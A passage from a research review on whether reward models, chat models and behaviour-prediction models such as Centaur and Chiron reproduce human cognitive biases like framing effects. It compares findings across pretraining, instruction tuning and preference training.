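The weighted method also raised a second language model's accuracy, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness barely changed. On a smaller dataset that includes the conjunction fallacy, the weighted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for equal weights. Its improvement over the untrained model on that dataset was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

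The gains depended on whether the judge could recognize the bias. The method beat equal weighting by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the judge's knowledge of biases, which the weights pass on to the trained model.

Horter and colleagues generated the biased labels themselves, without raters, by marking the biased response as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons. Their experiment tests what happens when labels contain a bias that is visible in the prompt and response. They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides that someone's stated preference is not their real one.

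The method would be harder to apply to the disease problem than to the Linda problem. A judge can detect the conjunction fallacy from a single choice. To detect a framing effect, it would need choices made under both wordings, but this judge examines one comparison at a time.

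## Whether models trained to predict people reproduce people's inconsistencies

A model trained on raters' labels may not learn a framing effect that the labels contain. The best models to check are those trained to predict human judgement. These include reward models, which are used in preference training, and other language models that psychologists have trained on people's choices in experiments. Researchers have also trained models on labels with known mistakes to measure how many the models copy.

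### One-word answers to "best" and "worst"

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for framing effects in ten publicly available reward models. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

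To analyze the scores, they used published lists that rate how positive or negative words are. For each model and question, they fitted one line relating score to rating for the positive words and another for the negative words. A steeper line means the model's scores differ more between mild and strong words.

| Question | Words with the steeper line | Models that showed this |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | 8 of 10 |
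| Best thing ever | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | 5 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues compare this with a human framing effect. People choose between two vacations, one with striking advantages and equally striking drawbacks, and one that is mild in both respects. They tend to pick the striking vacation both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. These answers conflict, because canceling one vacation means keeping the other.

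The reward models' scores don't conflict in this way. "Best" and "worst" are different questions with different good answers, and a model that tracks how good things are could easily produce the same pattern. "Love" is a better answer than "stationery" for the best thing ever, but "traffic" and "murder" are both wrong, so there is little reason to score them differently. The difference between traffic and murder matters a great deal when the question is about the worst thing. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, which isn't a contradiction either.

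A closer copy of the human experiment would describe both vacations to a reward model and ask either which to keep or which to cancel. Let K be the model's score for the answer "the striking one" minus its score for "the mild one" when asked which to keep, and let C be the same difference when asked which to cancel. If the scores are consistent, K and C have opposite signs or are both zero. In the human pattern, both are positive.

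Christian and colleagues also point out that raters usually say which response is better, not which is worse. They suspect this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which would be a drawback when trying to prevent harmful ones. If they are right, the wording of the raters' task affects the scores, although half of the models did not show the expected reversal under "worst".

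The same experiments give a rough idea of how closely reward models follow human judgement. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 volunteers made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the reward models and the volunteers was 0.29, so a model and the volunteers put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. The volunteers were not the raters who supplied the training data, and they saw pictures, so the models probably follow their own raters more closely.

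Some of the disagreement has another source. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have caused this gap, because names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in rejected responses. A reward model can therefore fail to track what is good because of a coincidence in its training data, even if no rater holds the view its scores imply.

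### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Other researchers have changed the wording of a prompt or response while trying to keep its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the items in a standard test, in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Paraphrasing, for example, turned "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". Other changes added typing errors, quotation marks around the text, or a meaningless phrase.

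Wu and colleagues mainly checked whether the better response still scored higher after a change, because a change can reasonably affect both scores. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses might make each look slightly worse, but it shouldn't change their order. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance.

One of the drops in accuracy appears to have occurred because the models relied partly on layout. In the mathematics items of the original test, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Research on human framing effects does not predict this error.

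Paraphrases usually did less damage than the other changes. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way, then trained another with an extra term in its objective that penalizes different scores for a response and its paraphrase. For a prompt x, a response y with a human score s, and a paraphrase y′, training minimizes the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

where R is the reward model's score and α, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the wording changed.

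| Test items | Ordinary model, paraphrases | Ordinary model, other changes | Penalized model, paraphrases | Penalized model, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

These figures understate how often the ranking changed. A 5-point loss could mean that 5% of rankings went from right to wrong, or that 15% went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right.

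The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on the original wording, from 93.6% to 90.5% for chat. But when Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select or train on responses, a language model acting as judge rated the results from the penalized one better in up to 59% of cases.

The penalty would not directly remove the framing effect in the disease problem, because it applies to paraphrased responses and the gain-loss wording is in the prompt. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts during training, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments.

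*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) varied the prompts given to reward models. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one style the right choice. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation suitable for teenagers. Each prompt had two paraphrases, and a reward model passed the consistency test if it ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

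The most accurate of the dedicated reward models passed in 58% of cases. The test is strict, because swapping two nearly equal responses counts as a failure. If a ranking passes when each of its three neighboring pairs stays in order, and the pairs change independently, a 58% pass rate means each pair stayed in order about 83% of the time. General language models did much worse when asked to write out a ranking of the four responses. One small model passed in 1.6% of cases, and a much larger one in 16%.

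Language models wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning slightly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this for their tests, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which tested more reward models on the same benchmark, repeats the warning. A more basic limitation is that neither test includes people's rankings under the same paraphrases. The results show that reward models are sensitive to wording, but not that they respond to it as raters do.

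If ordinary paraphrases often change a reward model's ranking, one reversal between the gain and loss wordings of the disease problem is weak evidence of a human framing effect. A researcher would need to test many such problems, compare the gain and loss wordings with ordinary paraphrases of each problem, and check that any ranking changes beyond those caused by paraphrasing go in the same direction as people's.

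### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

Unlike reward models, which learn which responses people prefer, some models learn to predict what people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text and trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses. They scored the model only on those predictions, not on the instructions or other text.

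Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in these experiments better than Llama did. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of roughly 64% rather than 56%. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur did better than specialized psychological models, including one built on prospect theory, in all but one experiment.

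They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a gambling task that originally had two. Centaur again predicted people's choices better than Llama and the specialized models. It also did better than Llama in experiments on moral decisions and economic games, among others.

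Centaur's predictions were somewhat specific to people. In a study of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial agent with 35%. This control is useful for a framing test because a model that has learned a human pattern should predict people better than it predicts a system with different errors.

The new experiment furthest from Centaur's training data tested logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission exam. Binz and colleagues had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from that data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama, the model it started from, but still poorly. Its log loss was 1.65, compared with Llama's 1.92. A log loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only about 19% for the answers people actually gave, while a uniform guess would have given 20% if the questions had the exam's usual five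 options.

None of these results is a test of gain-loss framing, question order or the conjunction fallacy. Predicting how people choose between gambles is related to the disease problem, but a model could do it well without changing its prediction when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. Centaur's training data included experiments on decision-making and probabilistic reasoning, so anyone testing it on the classic problems would first need to check whether the 160 training experiments included similar ones.

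### Predicting the next choice and making every choice

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, objected that Centaur is much better at predicting people's next choice than at behaving like a person when it makes every choice itself. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly, and Centaur is given their earlier choices, which makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options and switches once. A rule that always predicts the previous choice will correctly predict 98 of the last 99, but if the same rule generates the choices, it will never switch.

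Namazova and colleagues tested this with a task in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other paid out 20% of the time, until the two rates swapped after 50 choices. Their data came from a simple learning model that responds to such a swap. Centaur predicted this model's next choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur made all the choices itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted.

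The researchers disagree about a second task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar average reward, 54.1 compared with 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues did not find the human pattern in how often Centaur chose the better option as the task went on. Both results could be correct, because two sets of choices can have the same average reward but change differently over time. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made substantially more errors than people.

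In the disease problem, each student made one choice, so a model has no earlier choices to copy and can reproduce the framing effect only by responding to the wording. Good predictions in repeated tasks, where a model can copy earlier choices, are therefore weak evidence that it would show the effect.

Other critics question what successful prediction would prove about Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that some of the model's success may come from hidden regularities in the training data.

 

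*Not Even Wrong* (2025) comments on the limits of prediction as explanation, but it also recognizes the value of the large, uniform dataset and of a method that spares researchers from designing a new model for every task. The mechanism matters less for the question about raters than it does in psychology, because a model that reproduces people's errors through a different mechanism still behaves as an approval predictor. But if the model relies on regularities in a particular dataset, its errors may stop matching people's when the problems change.

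### Effects in experiments the model has not seen

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained to reproduce how whole groups of people respond. Individual answers from social science experiments are rarely public, so the researchers created virtual participants whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and differences between groups. They trained Chiron on virtual participants for 63 experiments and tested it on 15 other experiments.

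Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the human effect in 38 of 42 comparisons (90.5%). For 25 effects, Ye and colleagues also compared sizes using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Chiron's estimates were off by 0.22 on average, and those of leading general models by 1.25 to 3.90.

An error of 0.22 is small compared with the effect in the original disease problem, which was about 1.05 on a similar scale, but large compared with the average gain-loss effect of 0.31 in Kühberger's meta-analysis. A model with Chiron's accuracy could therefore predict the direction of a typical framing effect but still be far off on its size.

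General models overstate effects partly because their simulated participants are too similar to one another. Suppose two groups of people differ by half a point on average and the standard deviation within each group is one point, so d is 0.5. If a model gets the half-point difference right but its simulated participants have a standard deviation of only a quarter point, d becomes 2. Ye and colleagues attribute this lack of variety partly to preference training, which rewards a model for giving the answers raters favor, not for reproducing the share of people who would answer differently. Maximizing a reward model's score exaggerates the framing effect in the disease problem in much the same way.

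One example in Ye and colleagues' data is a workplace negotiation framed in two ways. But their overall figures combine many kinds of effect, so they don't establish that Chiron would reproduce the disease problem, an order effect or the conjunction fallacy without training on it. Chiron and Centaur are good evidence that a language model can learn to imitate people in unfamiliar experiments, but only indirect evidence about these three inconsistencies.

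Asking a general model to play a participant seems a poor substitute for training on people's answers. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published studies, including the disease problem, and tested ten general models under four sets of instructions. The best combination of model and instructions reached the same conclusion as the human studies about 59% of the time. The highest score for agreement on effect sizes was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than unrelated numbers.

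*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that seven general chat models also respond to gain-loss wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) illustrates why unfamiliar problems matter by comparing the decision model Jev's answers to an original problem and an edited version of it. Jev almost always chose the certain option in the loss wording of the original, and it chose that option in all 1,000 responses to the edited version. Judged by its choices alone, Jev barely reacted to the framing.

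In the edited problem, the loss wording lowered the probability that Jev gave to the risky option by 10.7 percentage points on average. People become more willing to take risks under that wording, and Jev's probabilities had shifted in the same direction as people's on the original problem. Because the shift reversed between the two versions, it doesn't look like a general tendency learned from people. An examiner who used only the original problem could have mistaken the shift for such a tendency.

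### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

People's errors are hard to study in training because researchers often don't know which labels are wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a large model, the student, on labels from a smaller one, the supervisor. They had the correct answers, so they could check whether the student learned the task or copied the supervisor's mistakes.

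They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

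A student can recover half of the gap and still repeat most of its supervisor's errors. Suppose the questions are yes-no and the student is right whenever the supervisor is. The supervisor is wrong on 40% of the questions, and the student corrects 15 of those 40 percentage points, so it repeats 62.5% of the supervisor's errors. Not all of these are copied, because under the same assumption a model at the 90% ceiling would share 25% of the supervisor's errors without ever seeing its labels. Only repeated errors beyond that 25% are evidence of copying.

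Burns and his OpenAI colleagues found that student models usually became more accurate than their supervisors. Larger students also agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though training rewarded agreement. This is evidence that a capable model need not reproduce the mistakes in its labels, probably because the larger models had already learned much about the tasks in pretraining and the labels mainly indicated which task to perform.

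Students improved on their supervisors much less in reward modelling, the setting closest to preference training, than in the other settings. When they learned from a weaker model's judgements of chatbot responses, they typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

The experiments also differ from training on human raters in a way that could make their results too optimistic. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to imitate, because little in the larger model's training rewarded learning what small models get wrong. Human mistakes, however, are common in pretraining text. Burns and his colleagues acknowledged that imitating people may be easier for future models than imitating a weak model was for their student models.

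Mistakes in training labels can do much more harm when they follow a pattern. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B could answer many of the questions correctly before training, but it almost stopped giving correct answers once biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one.

Two differences may explain the contrast with the larger students in the OpenAI experiments. Horter and colleagues designed every question to trigger a known bias, so a model could match most of the labels by choosing the biased response. The supervisor's errors in the OpenAI experiments were spread over many tasks and probably followed no such simple rule. Framing effects fall between these cases because they follow a regular pattern but would affect only a small share of the comparisons in an ordinary set of ratings. Most of the other labels would give a model no reason to learn them.

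## Whether the biases come from human feedback or from pretraining text

A human bias in a chatbot could come from raters' judgements or from the human writing used in pretraining. To find out which, researchers can test one model before and after a stage of training, or give different base models the same later training and compare the results. In before-and-after tests, biases often grow during later training. Experiments that vary the base model show that pretraining strongly influences which biases a model has. Few of these experiments measure gain-loss framing, and none trains a model on raters' answers to the classic framing problems.

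### The same models before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions on three human biases.

The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the larger prize. If both probabilities are four times as high, the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and people tend to choose the certain prize. Either choice is reasonable alone, but the two conflict under the standard theory of rational choice. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth zero, choosing the certain prize means that

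u(3000) > 0.8 · u(4000)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 · u(3000) > 0.2 · u(4000), so the same person should have chosen the smaller prize in the first problem too. Prospect theory attributes the switch to decision weights, which exaggerate the step from 80% to certainty.

The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior option changes a choice between two others. For example, shoppers choosing between a cheap phone and a better, more expensive one tend to shift toward the better one when they are also offered a third phone that costs even more and has a lower quality rating than the better one.

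Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People accept it more readily than an argument of the same form about made-up objects.

Itzhak and colleagues score each bias by taking the share of answers that pick a target option when the biasing feature is present and subtracting the share when it is absent. A model that picks the target 90% of the time with the feature and 70% without it scores 0.20. A positive score means the bias runs in the same direction as in humans.

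| Model | Certainty | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci), base | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002, instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003, instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
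| Flan-T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, base | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The certainty and belief scores rose with tuning in all three families, although T5's rise in certainty score was not statistically significant. Most of the increase in belief bias came with instruction tuning, before any human feedback. The best evidence that feedback is a source comes from the GPT-3 family, where the certainty score rose from 0.24 in DaVinci-002 to 0.67 in DaVinci-003. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained these models, so the rise could have other causes. GPT-4, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, had a lower certainty score than DaVinci-003 when the prompt included one example (0.20 compared with 0.43). However, its score for the decoy effect with an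 expensive target was much higher (0.38 compared with 0.00).

The decoy results are harder to interpret. The base GPT-3 model nearly always chose whichever option came last. Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that preference.

A base model can also score near zero because it does not understand the task. If it answers at random, it picks the target equally often with and without the biasing feature. Itzhak and colleagues found that belief bias in the GPT-3 family grew along with accuracy at logic, which fits this explanation. They also showed the base Mistral a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, and its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so unfamiliarity with the format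 does not explain every difference.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that a test's format can make tuning seem to cause a bias that was already there. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in the cue. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to switch from. Tuning seemed to increase the error in four model families in this format. When the base and tuned models were both given the questions as plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Across all six families, tuning significantly reduced the plain-text error in four and raised it in one, from 33% to 43%.

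### Swapping the instruction data

Two tuned models can differ because of their base models, their instruction data or chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They started with two models whose biases moved in opposite directions after tuning. Tuning moved OLMo-7B from 0.00 to −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5-11B from 0.09 to 0.17. On belief bias for valid arguments, it moved OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50.

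OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. Flan, the dataset used to tune T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, mostly as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples, producing 12 new models to compare with the two originals.

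Models should have similar bias scores if they share the source of the bias, either the instruction dataset or the pretrained base. The table shows average scores for the framing effect, one of the 32 biases in the experiment, with the range across the three seeds in parentheses.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan | Original tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.35 |
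| T5 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) | 0.44 |

In the new models, switching the base model changes the framing score by about 0.38 on average, while switching the instruction data changes it by only about 0.04. This is the most direct evidence that a framing effect can depend more on the base model than on later training. The original tuned models complicate this conclusion, because Flan-T5 has a larger framing effect than OLMo among them. Flan-T5's developers tuned it on the full Flan collection of 15 million examples, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used 350,000 examples and trained only a small set of added weights. More extensive tuning might have increased T5's framing effect, or the original score might be partly due to chance.

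#### Comparing all 32 biases at once

To compare the models' overall patterns, Itzhak and colleagues represented each model as a list of its 32 scores, which they call a bias vector:

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂)

Two models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. The researchers grouped the vectors first by base model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

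(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. An algorithm that divided the models into two groups without using any information about their training did no better on this measure. But the groups overlap heavily, since models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. In a more detailed analysis, which scored the individual scenarios behind 30 of the biases separately, the grouping by instruction data also did better than chance (0.034, compared with 0.066 for the base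 model). Pretraining had the larger influence in this experiment, but the instruction data also had some.

Random seeds also affected the results. When Itzhak and colleagues retrained OLMo on its original instruction data, its certainty scores were −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, which average about zero. The fall to −0.13 in the original model may have been partly due to chance. Belief bias for valid arguments was more consistent. All six new OLMo models had negative scores and all six new T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they learned from.

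OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so a difference between them may not come from their pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 or Mistral, both with about 7 billion parameters. These models also grouped by base model.

Cross-tuning changed the example responses that the models learned to imitate, but none of the new models was trained on raters' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that biases from pretraining can survive instruction tuning, though it can't show whether training on raters' preferences would add to them.

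### Identical preferences on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the question about approval in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, where they trained reward models on preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever that model has already learned. Christian and colleagues built some from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and others from Google's Gemma 2 2B. In each comparison, they used the same preferences, the same training settings and the Bradley-Terry formula, so only the starting model differed.

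They then reused the question from the earlier experiment on "best" and "worst", which asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. They compared the scores of agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), with those of communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built from Gemma did. Ten publicly available reward models had differed in the same way.

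Training on preferences narrowed the gap but did not always close it. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Christian and colleagues also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and they estimated that mitigating it took at least about 100,000 comparisons.

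Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both the Llama and Gemma versions after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of Llama and Gemma reward models from another research group still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group deliberately used a training method that preserved some of the base models' abilities, which may also have preserved their values.

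Meta and Google had already instruction-tuned the starting models, which could have contributed to the initial difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the pretrained-only versions of Llama and Gemma. The pattern therefore probably originated in pretraining, even if later tuning strengthened or weakened it.

The experiment shows that a reward model's scores reflect more than its raters' judgements, although a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a framing effect and neither answer is an error. Ordinary preference data probably includes few comparisons that would correct a gain-loss framing effect. If so, a reward model could inherit the effect from its base model even if its own raters never showed it.

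### Biases that appear after chatbot training

Other comparisons suggest that the biases come from later training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and chat models to study two biases. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would cause less harm. Yes-no bias is a tendency to give the same answer to opposite questions. For example, someone might answer "no" when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and also answer "no" when asked whether to stay on the call.

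The models showed a stronger omission bias than people do. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in questions about helping others, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, opposite wordings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

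To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was only pretrained, one had chatbot training, and the third, Centaur, was trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two did not.

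Training Centaur to predict people's own choices did not produce the two biases, while training models for what developers and users consider good chatbot behavior apparently did. Raters could approve of a cautious "no" each time without noticing that the model also answered "no" to the opposite question. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of responses are not enough to detect such biases.

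If this explanation is right, preference training can create inconsistencies that the raters' own answers don't have. A test for human framing effects alone would miss them. But chatbot training includes instruction tuning as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show that the raters are the cause. It could also exaggerate the effect of tuning if the pretrained Llama handled the questions poorly, as many of Gupta and colleagues' base models did in chat format.

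#### What a "no" means

In surveys, people tend to agree with statements put to them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models for this tendency and found that they leaned toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. This supports the view that the models' bias isn't copied from people's answers.

A model that leans toward "no" might favor the word itself, the position of that option, or rejecting proposals. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possible causes by reversing the question, changing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a yes-no bias of −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, and the model had no reliable preference for rejecting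 proposals.

GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, looked almost unbiased on the usual test, with a score of −0.08, but it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict when Huang used neutral labels. Huang tested only finished models, so the results can't show when these preferences arose. They do make it less likely that chatbot training always produces one general habit of saying "no".

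#### Pinpointing the stage

Some developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training, which allows a more precise comparison. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested such copies of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct for a bias toward harmless options. With plain-text questions, the bias stayed flat from pretraining through instruction tuning, then jumped when the developers trained the model on preferences.

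A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data compared a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's, while the Instruct model's data compared chat responses. This suggests that the content of the preferences mattered, not just the training method. This is good evidence that preference training can add a bias, but many developers want models to favor harmless options, and a model can do so while answering consistently across wordings.

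### Survey wording and typing errors

If raters pass their sensitivity to wording on to a model, preference training should make the model's reactions to wording more like people's. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found mostly the opposite. They took questions from American opinion surveys and changed them in five ways that are known to affect people:

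- They turned a neutral question into one that invites agreement.
- They replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", which can change people's answers even though the meaning is the same.
- They reversed the order of the answers.
- They added a "don't know" option.
- They removed the middle option from a scale.

They also introduced three kinds of spelling error, which do not noticeably change people's answers. The full set contained 2,578 pairs of questions, and each of nine models answered every question 50 times. A model that reacted like people would change its answers in the known direction for the first five changes and keep them steady for the spelling errors. None of the models did this. The largest base version of Llama 2 came closest, but it still reacted significantly to spelling errors for three of the five biases.

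Tjuatja and colleagues then compared base versions of Llama 2 with chat versions that had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. Most of the changes that affect people had less effect on the chat versions' answers, especially invitations to agree and the word "forbidden", though removing the middle option was an exception. Spelling errors affected the chat versions more. Where an error significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average. Instruction tuning alone had no clear effect, though the model used to check this was trained on different data than the chat versions.

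These results are evidence against models simply inheriting these biases from raters, at least for these models and survey questions. They fit better with the idea that base models pick up some human reactions from human writing, and that preference training then weakens those reactions and strengthens others. Greater certainty in the chat versions' answers would not explain the results on its own. It would leave less room for wording to change those answers, but it would also have made the chat versions less sensitive to spelling errors, and they became more sensitive.

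### How pretraining and later training combine

The formula for preference training helps explain why a base model's bias can grow, shrink or stay hidden. With the standard penalty, the best trained model satisfies

ln( P(sure) / P(gamble) ) = ln( π₀(sure) / π₀(gamble) ) + Δ/β

where π₀ refers to the starting model, Δ is the sure program's lead in score, and β is the penalty strength. The starting model's framing effect and the reward model's framing effect add together on this logarithmic scale.

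Suppose a starting model recommends the sure program 60% of the time when the disease problem is worded as gains and 40% of the time when it is worded as losses. The table shows what happens with three groups of raters when β is 1 and the reward model fits their choices perfectly.

| Raters' preferences | Sure program, gain wording | Sure program, loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference in either wording | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
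| Strong preference for the sure program in both (Δ = 3) | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| The same shift as the students in 1981 | 79% | 16% | 63 points |

The first group of raters has no framing effect, yet the trained model still has one. The second group also has none, and the model's effect nearly disappears from its recommendations because training has made the sure program so attractive that the wording rarely changes the choice. The model is still sensitive to wording, so the effect could return in a problem where the options were more evenly matched. With the third group, the effects from pretraining and from the raters reinforce each other.

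Huang uses a similar formula to distinguish a model that resists wording from one that is merely decided. The probability of choosing an option under two opposite forms of a question is

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is how strongly the model favors the option, m is how far the form of the question pushes it, and s is how gradually the choice changes as θ changes. When θ is far from zero, even a large m may have almost no visible effect.

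Gupta and colleagues found experimental evidence that later training can bring out a bias that a base model already has. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, the model then abandoned correct answers at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 examples of code had about the same effect.

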